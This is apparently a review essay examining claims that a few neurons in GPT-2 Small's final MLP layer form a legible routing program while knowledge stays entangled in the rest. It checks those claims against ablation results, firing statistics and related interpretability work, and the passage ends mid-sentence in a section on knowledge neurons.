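# Readable Routing Neurons and Distributed Knowledge in Language Models

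## What do routing, stored knowledge and legibility mean inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Facts it has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Interpretability research tries to explain how such networks work internally, and one of its oldest questions is whether each neuron has a single function. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. He assigned names and functions to 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons and interpreted them as a routing program. He argued that the knowledge this program routes remains entangled across roughly 3,040 other neurons.

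Taken at face value, that means someone could read how a model handles its knowledge without being able to read the knowledge itself. The claim comes from a single-author preprint on one small model, and it combines several claims under the words "routing", "knowledge" and "entangled". Separating them requires some idea of what a neuron in such a model does.

### From the residual stream to a single neuron

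GPT-2 Small represents each token position as a vector of 768 numbers and updates that vector through 12 layers. The running vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, and each part reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update as

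rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where rᵢ is the stream after layer i, aᵢ the attention output and mᵢ the MLP output. After the last layer the model turns the stream at each position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP processes each position separately (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). In "The capital of France is", attention can carry information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model predicts the next token. The MLP at that position can use only what is in the residual stream there. So if "Paris" appears in the stream near the end of the computation, an MLP may have added it, or attention may have brought it from another position. Any argument about where a model stores facts has to consider both possibilities.

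The MLP itself is one line of algebra, which Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, gives as

MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the 768-number vector from the stream, after a rescaling step. The matrix W_in and the constants b_in turn it into 3,072 numbers, one per neuron. GELU is a smooth function that acts on each number separately. It turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged. W_out then maps the 3,072 results back to 768 numbers, and b_out adds a constant to each.

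The same equation, with no approximation, is also a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ GELU(kᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ + b_out

The vector kᵢ is row i of W_in and vᵢ is column i of W_out. The product kᵢ · x measures how well the input x matches the pattern kᵢ. GELU turns this product into an activation, which scales vᵢ, and the neuron adds the result to the stream. The input therefore affects only how much of vᵢ the neuron adds.

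In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value, and based an influential account of MLP layers on this reading. They credit Sukhbaatar and colleagues with noticing the resemblance to a memory the year before. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 13 responded to text that broke off partway through a range of times, such as "from 7:00 pm Friday until". Keys in lower layers mostly detected surface patterns like a shared last word, while keys in upper layers more often detected a topic.

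This does not show that each neuron has one job. Annotators identified an average of 3.6 patterns per key, and they looked only at the strongest activations, whereas a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. A layer's output was also usually a blend. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every value vector in it, so most of what an MLP contributes to a prediction cannot be found in any one neuron.

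Each neuron in GPT-2 Small has 768 weights in its key, one bias, and 768 weights in its value, for a total of 1,537 parameters. A layer of 3,072 such neurons has about 4.7 million parameters, and the model has twelve of these layers. If a fact is distributed over even one layer, finding it means searching thousands of neurons and millions of parameters.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for studying neurons rather than the endlessly many other directions in a layer's activity. An MLP applies GELU to each hidden activation separately, so mixing the activations beforehand would change the result. Such coordinates form a privileged basis, which makes it sensible to ask whether a single neuron means something but doesn't guarantee that it does. Word embeddings have no privileged basis, because a random invertible transformation can be applied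 to them and undone in the weights that follow, giving an identical model with completely different coordinates. The same is true of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect its 412th number to mean anything on its own.

### Two things called routing

In Balogh's papers, routing concerns whether the MLP's correction is needed at all, which *Darkness Visible* describes as "deciding whether to intervene or abstain". Every token still passes through all 3,072 of the layer's neurons. Their contributions largely cancel on some tokens, leaving a small output, and add up to a large, specific change on others. A routing neuron in this sense is one whose activation tracks which of the two is happening.

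Routing can also mean selecting which stored content the model retrieves, such as facts about France rather than Germany. Every MLP neuron does this trivially, since its key determines when its own value is added to the residual stream. The claim that a neuron routes is interesting only when its activation controls the use of content stored in other neurons or layers. An access neuron, whose activation lets the model retrieve facts about one particular entity, would be an example.

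This report calls the two kinds of routing "intervention routing" and "retrieval routing". Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A neuron involved in intervention routing could reliably mark that the current prediction is uncertain without influencing which capital city the model names. Similarly, if a neuron gives the model access to what it knows about one person, which is retrieval routing, it may carry no information about whether a late layer should intervene.

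### An argument from the 1980s

The question of whether one unit can hold one item long predates transformers. It was central to connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that modelled the mind with networks of simple units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local representations, which use one unit per entity, with distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. When a pattern is inactive, it exists nowhere in the network, but the connection strengths allow the network to recreate it. Each connection helps store many patterns, so a particular item has no single location.

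Their running example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If gorillas have a similar pattern over the same units, the change in the weights also raises the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. This is generalization when the similarity is real, but the same mechanism causes interference when the items are unrelated. This is relevant when an edit to one fact in a language model spills over into others.

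They also saw no conflict between distributed storage and localized function, because a network still needs separate modules for different kinds of thing. To store who likes what, it can use one group of units for the agent and another for the thing liked, and represent each animal or food as a pattern over the whole group. They wrote that "what is localized is the role". A further pattern, representing the relation, would have to gate the interaction between the groups. This is very close to a split between local control and distributed content. It is a precedent for the idea, but it doesn't show that training by itself produces single neurons with control jobs, because they laid out the modules by hand and each was a group of units.

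Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the hypothesis that single units mean roughly what words mean, and held that concepts correspond to complex patterns over many units. On his account, knowledge lies in the connection strengths, which he described as the system's "program or knowledge". Balogh distinguishes a legible program from an opaque database, but in Smolensky's account the same weights are both, which gives no reason to expect a clear division between them.

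The modern term for much of this is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature looks slightly like activating others. The added capacity outweighs this interference when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once. Hinton and his co-authors had attached much the same condition to their own scheme. Gurnee and colleagues found an example of superposition in how a trained language model represents the phrase "social security". Each neuron involved fired on many unrelated word sequences, and only a combination of them picked out the phrase.

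### Four properties that come apart

"Distributed", "unreadable", "entangled" and "important" describe four separate properties, and each needs its own test. Discussions of neurons and knowledge often treat these properties as if they always occur together.

Whether a model stores an item locally or in distributed form depends on how many units hold it. The fact that Paris is the capital of France would be local if one neuron alone supplied "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and distributed if a thousand neurons each pushed the prediction slightly towards "Paris".

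A neuron or direction is legible if a short statement predicts when it fires and what it does. The key that responds to text ending in "substitutes" comes close, at least for its strongest activations, while a neuron that fires on unrelated phrases does not. A legible feature need not be local. Word embeddings, for example, have a direction that corresponds to gender, which is why subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". That direction runs across many coordinates but can be described in one word. A local feature can also be illegible. Elhage and colleagues imagine a protein-folding network that has discovered an important chemical structure unknown to science. If a single neuron were devoted to that structure, it would be local, but nobody could say what it meant.

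Much recent work tries to recover legible units from a distributed code with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an added network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers disagree about how much SAEs are needed. Arora and colleagues report that, for the computations they tested, MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues for the claim in its title. However, a sparse description isn't necessarily legible, because a short list of relevant neurons can still include some that nobody can describe.

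Two facts stored across the same units are separable if one can be changed without affecting the other, and entangled otherwise. For example, a memory with two units can store two facts by adding up the products of each fact's value (v₁ or v₂) with its key pattern. If the keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both facts use both units, but the keys are perpendicular. Reading the memory with the first key therefore returns 2v₁ and nothing of v₂, so one can rewrite fact 2 without changing fact 1. If fact 2 instead has the key (1, 0.5), the facts are still distributed across both units, but they are entangled, because the same reading returns 2v₁ + 1.5v₂ and every change to fact 2 alters what is read for fact 1.

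Balogh calls his roughly 3,040 neurons entangled because he could not describe them one by one with his manual method, though he allows that an SAE might resolve more structure among them. This shows only that they are illegible by one method. Showing that they are entangled would require changing a single fact and measuring the damage to the other facts.

Distinguishing a cause from a correlate requires intervention. Ablation means setting a component's activation to zero, or to its average over some dataset, and measuring how the model's performance changes. A common measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 32 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 32 tokens. Balogh's most conspicuous routing neuron is a correlate by this test,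 because it indicates which regime the layer is in but zeroing it changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Arora and colleagues found neurons with a causal role when they studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. The behaviour survived almost entirely when they left about 200 MLP neurons intact and held the others at their averages, and it nearly disappeared when they held only those 200 at their averages. A null result is harder to interpret, since other neurons that carry the same signal can make up for the missing one.

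## What did the study of GPT-2's last MLP layer find?

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (March 2026), Balogh asked whether a smooth formula could describe what an MLP layer in GPT-2 Small does to its input. He found none that fitted well, so he looked instead at which neurons were on or off for each token. This led him to eight routing neurons in layer 11, the last of the model's twelve layers (he numbers them from 0). A month later, in *Darkness Visible*, he named 19 more neurons in the same layer and wrote out the whole arrangement as a short program. Both papers use about 500,000 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

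### Finding the neurons

Without GELU, an MLP would be a linear map (one matrix multiplication plus a constant). The distance between a layer's output and its best linear approximation therefore measures how much the nonlinearity matters for a given token. Balogh (2026) had already tried such approximations on GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*. Replacing a single MLP with a fitted linear map raised perplexity by 1.6% at the least affected layer and by 12.3% at the last one. Whether a token needed the nonlinear computation depended far more on its context than on which word it was. Of the tokens that seemed to need it in one set of Wikipedia articles, 149 also appeared in a second set, and only 47 of those still needed it there.

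For layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, Balogh recorded the MLP's input xᵢ and output yᵢ at every token position i. He then used least squares to find the matrix W and constant b that best predict the outputs from the inputs:

ŷᵢ = Wxᵢ + b

δᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ

The remainder δᵢ is the part of the output that the linear map misses. Polynomials of degree 2 to 7 explained at most 26% of its variance on held-out tokens, so Balogh gave up on smooth formulas. He sorted the tokens by the length of δᵢ, treating the bottom 25% as near-linear and the top 5% as highly nonlinear. He counted a neuron as firing on a token if its activation exceeded 0.1. He then compared how often each of the layer's 3,072 neurons fired in the two groups and kept the neurons with the largest differences. In the table below, N2123 means neuron 2123.

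| Neuron | Firing rate, near-linear tokens | Firing rate, highly nonlinear tokens | Balogh's label in March | Balogh's label in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2123 | 0.4% | 80.7% | Exception handler | Exception indicator |
| N2 | 99.1% | 26.1% | General punctuation | Clausal continuation |
| N2361 | 93.2% | 22.6% | Subordinate clauses | Syntactic elaboration |
| N2460 | 86.1% | 19.8% | Content words | Relational embedding |
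| N2928 | 80.4% | 16.2% | Default-ON | Sequential structure |
| N1831 | 79.9% | 17.7% | Default-ON | Discourse coherence |
| N1245 | 82.3% | 20.8% | Default-ON | Argument structure |
| N2600 | 74.7% | 16.1% | Default-ON | Concrete reference |

Seven of these neurons fire on most near-linear tokens and are mostly inactive on highly nonlinear ones. Balogh calls them consensus neurons. N2123 does the opposite, and he calls it the exception neuron, or a monitor that detects when the other seven fail to agree. This description is metaphorical, because all neurons in an MLP layer compute in parallel from the same input, so N2123 doesn't receive the others' outputs. "Agreement" means that several neurons are active on the same token, and N2123 can track it only because its key responds to inputs that the other seven keys don't match.

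### The agreement gradient

Balogh's main result comes from counting how many of the seven consensus neurons fire on each token.

| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | N2123 firing rate | Average length (norm) of the MLP's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 |
| 1 of 7 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 |
| 2 of 7 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 |
| 3 of 7 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 |
| 4 of 7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 |
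| 5 of 7 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 |
| 6 of 7 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 |
| 7 of 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 |

As the number of active consensus neurons rises from 0 to 7, N2123 goes from firing almost always to almost never, and the layer's average output shrinks to little more than a third of its length. Balogh interprets the two ends of the table as the two regimes of intervention routing, in which the layer makes little net change to the residual stream when all seven neurons are active and a large one when none is. But the averages change gradually, with no visible jump between the regimes. Nearly three quarters of tokens have at least five consensus neurons firing, so the low-count end, where the layer's output is largest, covers a small part of the text.

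Balogh also reports that N2123 is 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each consensus neuron, which he calls a hard IF/ELSE. The percentage is the share of tokens on which only one of the two neurons fires, out of those on which at least one does. It is high for almost any pairing of a neuron that is usually on with one that is usually off. The consensus neuron N2 fires on 78.3% of tokens and N2123 on 11.3%, so two unrelated neurons with these rates would already be 89% exclusive, compared with the 95.7% that Balogh measured. His counts also imply that N2 fires on about a third of the tokens where N2123 fires. That is far less overlap than chance would produce, but a hard IF/ELSE would have none.

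The gradient is more robust. It stays monotonic when the firing threshold varies from 0.01 to 1.0, and in all 10,000 random resamplings of the data. Balogh also drew 1,000 random sets, each with seven neurons that fire on more than half of tokens and one that fires on 1% to 10%. Between 0/7 and 7/7, the firing rate of N2123 changes by 94.3 percentage points, while the largest change in any random set was 53.5. Only ten random sets had a higher ratio of output norms than the real set, but 220 had higher exclusivity, which Balogh acknowledges partly reflects base rates.

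Beating random sets is a fairly weak test, however, because Balogh chose the real neurons out of 3,072 for how strongly their firing shifts with nonlinearity. He also ran a control on an untrained GPT-2 Small with random weights, where N2123 fired on about 78% of tokens whatever the other seven did, and the output norm was the same at every level. This shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce the gradient for these eight positions. Repeating the whole search in the untrained network would have been a more demanding test, because N2123 has no special status there.

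Balogh gives separate evidence for the word "binary" in "binary routing." He trained a classifier to pick out the most nonlinear quarter of tokens, using the eight neurons that best separate moderately nonlinear tokens from near-linear ones. These are not the eight neurons in the table. The classifier was right 79.2% of the time using the neurons' on/off states and 78.8% using their exact activations. The on/off states therefore lose nothing for this purpose, but neither version does much better than the 75% that always answering "not in the top quarter" would score. Exact activations did help predict the size of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variance compared with 22% for the on/off states. This fits Balogh's summary that the decision to intervene is discrete while the size of the correction is not.

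### Three tiers of exception neurons

The April paper adds 19 neurons that Balogh considers part of what happens when N2123 is active. It also changes the definition of "active". In the March paper, N2123 exceeded 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and 1.0 on 6.2%. In the April paper, Balogh reports that the neuron's absolute activation exceeds 0.1 on 70.9% of tokens, and he defines an exception as an activation above 1.0, which occurs on 11.3%. GELU outputs can dip slightly below zero, so taking absolute values would add some tokens at the lower threshold, but it cannot change how often the neuron exceeds 1.0. The share of tokens on which no consensus neuron fires also differs, at 2.3% in March and 0.1% in April. Balogh does not explain these differences, which mean that figures from the two papers may describe different sets of tokens.

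Among the tokens where N2123 exceeds 1.0, Balogh grouped 20 neurons by how often they fire:

- The Core consists of N2123 and four others, which fire on 90% to 100% of these tokens and supply 54% of the output norm. Their value vectors point towards "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma. Balogh calls this a vocabulary reset, which pulls the prediction towards generic words before other neurons adjust it to the context.
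- The ten Differentiators fire on 35% to 88% of these tokens and supply 23% of the norm. In his account they lower the probability of wrong candidates, and some help to complete words that the tokenizer has split into pieces.
- The five Specialists fire on 14% to 37% and supply 4%. They respond to structural boundaries, as N737 does to paragraph breaks.

Balogh describes the Core as a fused "mega-neuron" because its members consistently fire together. He measures this with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both neurons in a pair fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Pairs in the Core score between 0.91 and 0.998. He points out that two independent neurons, each firing on 95% of tokens, would score about 0.90. But when neurons are almost always on, a high score can come from their firing rates alone, since two independent neurons that each fire on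 99.9% of tokens would score 0.998.

It is also unclear how specific the tiers are to exceptions. Balogh tested whether the named neurons fire more often when N2123 does. The firing rate of N584, a Differentiator, rose from 6.2% of tokens to 8.3%, while 15 of the named neurons stayed within 2% of their usual rate. He seems to have used the lower threshold for N2123 here, which would hide some of the difference, but on these numbers much of the "exception handler" is about as active on ordinary tokens as on exceptions.

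### What the tiers write to the vocabulary

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already described four of the 20 neurons differently in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Balogh places two of them, N2123 and N2910, in the Core and the other two, N584 and N2378, among the Differentiators. Neither of his papers cites this earlier work, which concerns the model's last two steps. After layer 11, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the residual stream's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The unembedding matrix then converts the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

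About a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions have almost no influence on any logit. A neuron that writes a long vector along these dimensions promotes no word directly, but it increases the stream's standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides everything else by a larger number. All the logits shrink together, which flattens the probabilities while leaving the ranking of the words almost unchanged. Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons, after entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. They compared six of them, including these four, with 100 randomly chosen neurons. They set each neuron to its average activation, once with LayerNorm's scale allowed to change and once with it held fixed. Holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect of the entropy neurons and made no significant difference for the random ones.

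This matters for Balogh's labels, because listing the words that a value vector points towards reveals little about a neuron that writes mostly in directions that barely affect the vocabulary. Balogh calls N584 and N2378 a suppression pair. For N2378 at least, Stolfo and colleagues give a more specific account, in which it lowers the model's confidence in every candidate at once. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 becomes very confident about the next token, and N2378 counteracts this. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Reducing confidence is still a control function that can be named, and it is arguably better supported than suppressing wrong candidates. The same mechanism may help explain why removing the Core raises perplexity by only 0.2%, even though the Core can supply more than half of the output norm.

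### The program, and one prompt

Balogh's pseudocode combines these groups by counting how many of the seven consensus neurons fire and checking whether N2123 fires. If N2123 fires, the Core resets the prediction towards common words, the Differentiators suppress wrong candidates and repair word fragments, and the Specialists mark boundaries. If N2123 doesn't fire and at least five consensus neurons do, the layer's intervention does slightly more harm than good on average, but the model cannot skip it. In either case, the remaining 3,040 or so neurons amplify or suppress what is already in the residual stream. Because N2123 is only a correlate, the "if" describes which neurons tend to be active together, and the network contains no such branch.

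Balogh illustrates the tiers with the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". He takes the residual stream just before the layer-11 MLP, adds the output of one group of neurons at a time, and checks the model's prediction at each stage. Before the MLP, the prediction is "moon". Adding the Core shifts it towards "the", and adding the Differentiators lowers some wrong candidates. Adding the remaining neurons returns the prediction to "moon", with the rest of the probability spread differently over other words. Ten of the 12 prompts followed this pattern, and the other two involved predicting the first piece of a split word.

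Balogh chose the order of these stages. The model adds all the contributions at once and never predicts "the" along the way, and a different order would give different intermediate predictions. Any division of the neurons into groups would add up to the layer's original output almost perfectly, as his four parts do, so the match is not evidence for his grouping. He attributes the initial "moon" to attention, but in what appears to be the same example, his layer-by-layer readings show "moon" overtaking "planet" at the MLP of layer 10.

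### The labels and the leftover neurons

Balogh acknowledged in March that the names in the program are post-hoc descriptions. He looked at the tokens on which each neuron fired most and wrote down what they seemed to have in common. He did not check the labels against a part-of-speech tagger or SAE features, and he advises against treating them as established facts. Some labels changed within a month. N2460 went from "content words" to "relational embedding", and the April evidence includes it firing on the function words "an", "into" and "per". Balogh reports no test of whether the labels predict firing on new text, which they would have to do for the neurons to be legible.

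A larger disagreement is about what a lack of consensus means. In March, the tokens with no consensus neurons firing are function words such as "a" and "to", after which the next token is easy to predict. In April, Balogh puts paragraph breaks and rare word fragments at that end of the scale, where the model is least confident, and function words and punctuation at the other end. The changed counts may explain the difference, since the April group contains only 206 tokens. But the April interpretation, that consensus means predictable text, is close to the reverse of what the March figures suggest.

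Balogh got the entangled neurons by subtracting the 27 named neurons from the layer's 3,072, which leaves 3,045, or about 3,040 in his rounding. He selected the named neurons for how their firing relates to nonlinearity or to N2123, so a neuron with a different clear job would end up in the remainder by default. This seems to have happened to at least one neuron, N2821. In March, Balogh found that it fires in most of the on/off patterns typical of moderately nonlinear tokens. The pattern in which N2821 is the only one of eight neurons to fire is 41 times as common on those tokens as on near-linear ones, and picks out function words such as "a", "and" and "is". Balogh called N2821 a gateway to nonlinear correction, but it is not among the 27 neurons of the April program, so it now counts as part of the opaque remainder.

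### The other eleven layers

In the March paper, Balogh also repeated the analysis on all 12 layers to look for similar structure elsewhere in the network, and divided the layers into three phases.

Layers 0 to 3, which Balogh calls the scaffold, stay close to linear. Layers 1, 2 and 3 each have one gateway neuron, which appears in at least 17 of the 20 patterns most typical of moderately nonlinear tokens, but they have no consensus neurons. Layer 0 instead has an exception neuron and one consensus neuron. In layers 4 to 6, the diffuse phase, he found neither gateway nor consensus neurons. In layers 7 to 11, the decision phase, every layer has an exception neuron. Layer 7 has one consensus neuron, layer 8 has three and layer 11 has seven. The average length of δ grows from about 8–12 in the scaffold to 44 in layer 11, but he does not divide it by the size of each layer's output, so part of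 the growth may reflect larger outputs in later layers.

Balogh concludes that routing emerges with depth, as the model moves from extracting features to making decisions. The evidence for this is weaker in the middle of the decision phase than at the two ends of the progression. His table lists no consensus neurons for layer 9 but still reports a monotonic consensus gradient there, which is hard to interpret with no neurons to count. The table lists three for layer 10, though he writes that there is no clear group of them in either layer.

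In April, Balogh surveyed the layers again with stricter criteria, this time looking for groups of neurons that fire together, and concluded that only layer 11 has a legible routing program. The highest Jaccard similarity he found in any earlier layer was 0.384, compared with 0.998 in the Core of layer 11. But when he ran the automatic search on layer 11, the highest similarity was 0.123. The search had missed the Core, so its failure to find a similar group in the other layers is weak evidence that none exists.

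## Do the named neurons control anything, and do the others store facts?

Balogh intervened on the model to test both halves of his account, the legible program and the entangled knowledge. The results support less than he claims, and they partly contradict his account of the entangled knowledge.

### What removing the neurons does

When Balogh set N2123 to zero, perplexity changed by less than 0.1% at every level of consensus. Forcing the neuron on for tokens with full consensus also made no measurable difference. He concluded that it is "diagnostic, not causal", and compared it to a vote-counting display that someone could unplug without changing the election.

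Neurons in one MLP compute in parallel, so N2123 cannot switch its neighbours on or off. Layer 11 is the last layer, so no later neuron receives its output either. N2123 can only add its own value vector to the residual stream just before the final LayerNorm and the unembedding. The same is true of the other 26 named neurons, so none of them could gate the rest of the layer. A neuron that routes in the causal sense would have to sit earlier in the network. The architecture does not settle how much the named neurons themselves contribute to the prediction.

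Balogh measured this by zeroing the 20 exception neurons tier by tier over 204,800 tokens. The last row of the table comes from a separate run in his March paper, where he removed the whole MLP over about 499,000 tokens.

| Set to zero | Neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 31.79 | 31.86 | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 31.79 | 32.20 | +1.3% |
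| Specialists | 5 | 31.79 | 31.69 | −0.3% |
| All exception neurons | 20 | 31.79 | 32.44 | +2.1% |
| Whole MLP | 3,072 | 32.3 | 37.7 | +16.9% |

Removing the 20 exception neurons lowers log-probability about an eighth as much as removing the entire layer, which is a large effect for less than 1% of the neurons. But Balogh didn't remove 20 other neurons with equally large outputs for comparison, so these neurons may matter only because their outputs are large. The effects of removing the three tiers separately add up to just 1.2%, compared with 2.1% when he removed them together, which suggests that the tiers partly make up for one another. Neither paper reports an ablation of the seven consensus neurons, although the pseudocode starts by counting them.

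Zeroing is a crude test for neurons that are nearly always active. Most of the Core seems to be about as active on ordinary tokens as on exceptions, so zeroing it mainly removes a constant. Holding each neuron at its average activation would remove only the variation, which any token-by-token control would depend on. The Core's effect does vary with the token. Without the Core, perplexity rises by 2.4% at low consensus and falls by 0.4% at high consensus, where most tokens are.

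### What a readable indicator offers

The consensus neurons are useful because their firing helps predict how much the layer will matter for a token, even if they don't control that effect. Balogh removed the MLP's entire output and grouped the resulting damage by how many of the seven neurons were firing.

| Consensus neurons firing | Perplexity with MLP | Perplexity without MLP | Increase | Share of the MLP's total benefit |
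|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% | 5% |
| 1 of 7 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 32.6% | 7% |
| 2 of 7 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% | 7% |
| 3 of 7 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26.7% | 8% |
| 4 of 7 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% | 12% |
| 5 of 7 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 17.6% | 20% |
| 6 of 7 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% | 26% |
| 7 of 7 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% | 16% |

The last column is derived from his other figures by weighting the change in log-probability at each level by the number of tokens at that level. The weighted changes can be added across levels because changing the last MLP at one position cannot affect the prediction at any other.

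Removing the layer hurts about four times as much when no consensus neurons fire as when all seven do. Someone replacing the layer with an approximation that uses less compute could therefore use the seven neurons' on/off values to find the tokens where a bad approximation would do the most damage. The values would not show where the layer can be ignored, because about 61% of its total benefit comes from tokens with at least five consensus neurons firing, which each gain less but are far more common.

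An indicator that nothing depends on can also stop working unnoticed. Further training could weaken the link between N2123 and the layer's activity without making the model's predictions worse. Balogh established the link only on Wikipedia articles, and his papers don't show whether it holds for dialogue or computer code.

Balogh tested whether N2123 responds to uncertainty about syntax. In "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle", readers tend to take "the vet" as the object of "struggled" and have to reinterpret the sentence at "took". He compared 15 such sentences with versions that use a verb like "scratched", which can take an object. At the word that resolves the ambiguity, N2123's average activation was almost the same in both versions (0.102 and 0.105). He infers that it tracks uncertainty about vocabulary rather than syntax, though with 15 pairs he could have detected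 only a fairly large difference. He also reports that the versions with verbs like "scratched" surprised GPT-2 more in 10 of the 15 pairs, by a median of 3.1 bits. His list of the pairs gives 8 of 15 and a median of 0.3 bits, so the "reversed" effect he describes may not exist.

### How the average probability can fall while predictions improve

According to the "else" branch of Balogh's pseudocode, the MLP does slightly more harm than good at high consensus. He bases this on the April data, in which the MLP raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average when no consensus neurons fire, but lowers it by 0.004 when five fire and by 0.020 when all seven do. He therefore proposes skipping the MLP at full consensus, which he expects to save computation and improve the predictions for those tokens. But in March he had found that removing the MLP from tokens with full consensus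 raises their perplexity by 10.1%.

Both results can be correct, because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability. Suppose the MLP changes the probability of the correct token from 0.90 to 0.80 at one position and from 0.01 to 0.05 at another:

- The mean probability falls from 0.455 to 0.425.
- The mean log-probability rises from −2.36 to −1.61, so perplexity falls from 10.5 to 5.0.

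The drop in probability at the first position is larger in absolute terms, but the probability at the second rises fivefold, and log-probability depends on ratios. GPT-2's training also maximized log-probability, and by that measure the layer helps at every level of consensus.

A drop in confidence would explain why high probabilities fall and low ones rise, and the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues described in this same layer would cause such a drop. Balogh did not test this explanation, and it cannot fully account for the MLP's effect. Lower confidence leaves the ranking of the words almost unchanged, but at full consensus the MLP moved the correct token into first place at 7,674 positions and out of it at 3,530, making the model's top guess right about 5 percentage points more often.

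The April and March papers count consensus differently, so comparing them is risky, but the March paper contains the same apparent conflict within a single set of tokens. At full consensus, Balogh reports that the MLP multiplies the correct token's probability by 0.85, and also that removing the MLP raises perplexity by 10.1%. In April, he left to future work how much the proposed shortcut would hurt predictions, but this can be calculated from his March figures. Skipping the MLP only at full consensus would raise perplexity over the whole text by about 2.5%.

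### Are the facts in the other 3,040 neurons?

Balogh tested whether the unnamed neurons store facts jointly, using 160 prompts from 15 categories, including capitals, chemistry and music, each with one correct continuation. He added up the unnamed neurons' contributions to the residual stream, largest first, and ranked the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary by the result. When he summed the raw value vectors, ignoring how active each neuron was, the correct token never reached the top 10. When he scaled the vectors by the neurons' activations, the correct token reached the top 10 for 18 prompts (11%), and its median rank was about 1,900.

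The successes were mostly phrases with few plausible endings. After "300,000 km per", the sum's top prediction was "second". For the capital of France it ranked "Paris" 6,092nd, and for the language of Germany it ranked "German" 45,848th. None of the 15 capitals reached the top 10. In the "base" column of Balogh's table, apparently the model's ordinary prediction, "Paris" is fifth and "German" is fourth. GPT-2 therefore came close to these answers, but the unnamed neurons of layer 11 did not supply them.

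This is reasonable evidence against storage in that layer, but it has two gaps. The overall median rank of 1,900 is much better than the roughly 25,000 that a random order would give. This may be because common words rank high whatever the prompt, which Balogh could have checked by scoring each answer against the wrong prompts. Ranking words by the MLP's output alone also doesn't show how the layer changes the final probabilities, since it could make "Paris" more likely by lowering the scores of the closest alternatives.

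The result fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which places the knowledge in the 3,040 neurons. In the body, Balogh writes that "knowledge arrives through the residual stream via attention" and that these neurons amplify or suppress it. If that is right, the neurons are still opaque, but they aren't the database that he contrasts with the legible program. They must do something useful, because removing the whole MLP harms the model far more than removing the exception neurons, but neither paper establishes what they do.

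"Via attention" also doesn't explain where the model stores a fact, since an MLP in any of the eleven earlier layers may have supplied what attention carries. Balogh cites a 2023 study in which Geva and colleagues found that MLPs in the middle layers promote correct answers. To reconcile this with his own result, he suggests that the last layer receives a nearly finished prediction and only corrects it. That is plausible, but his negative result then covers only one of the twelve MLPs. His layer-by-layer readings also vary between prompts. "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from layer 0 onwards, while "second" becomes the top prediction in the speed-of-light prompt only at layer 11.

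### Do single neurons hold single facts?

Balogh's other test of storage concerns an earlier and much-cited idea. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. They gave each neuron a score by raising its activation from 0 to its actual value w̄ and adding up the effect on P, the probability of the correct answer:

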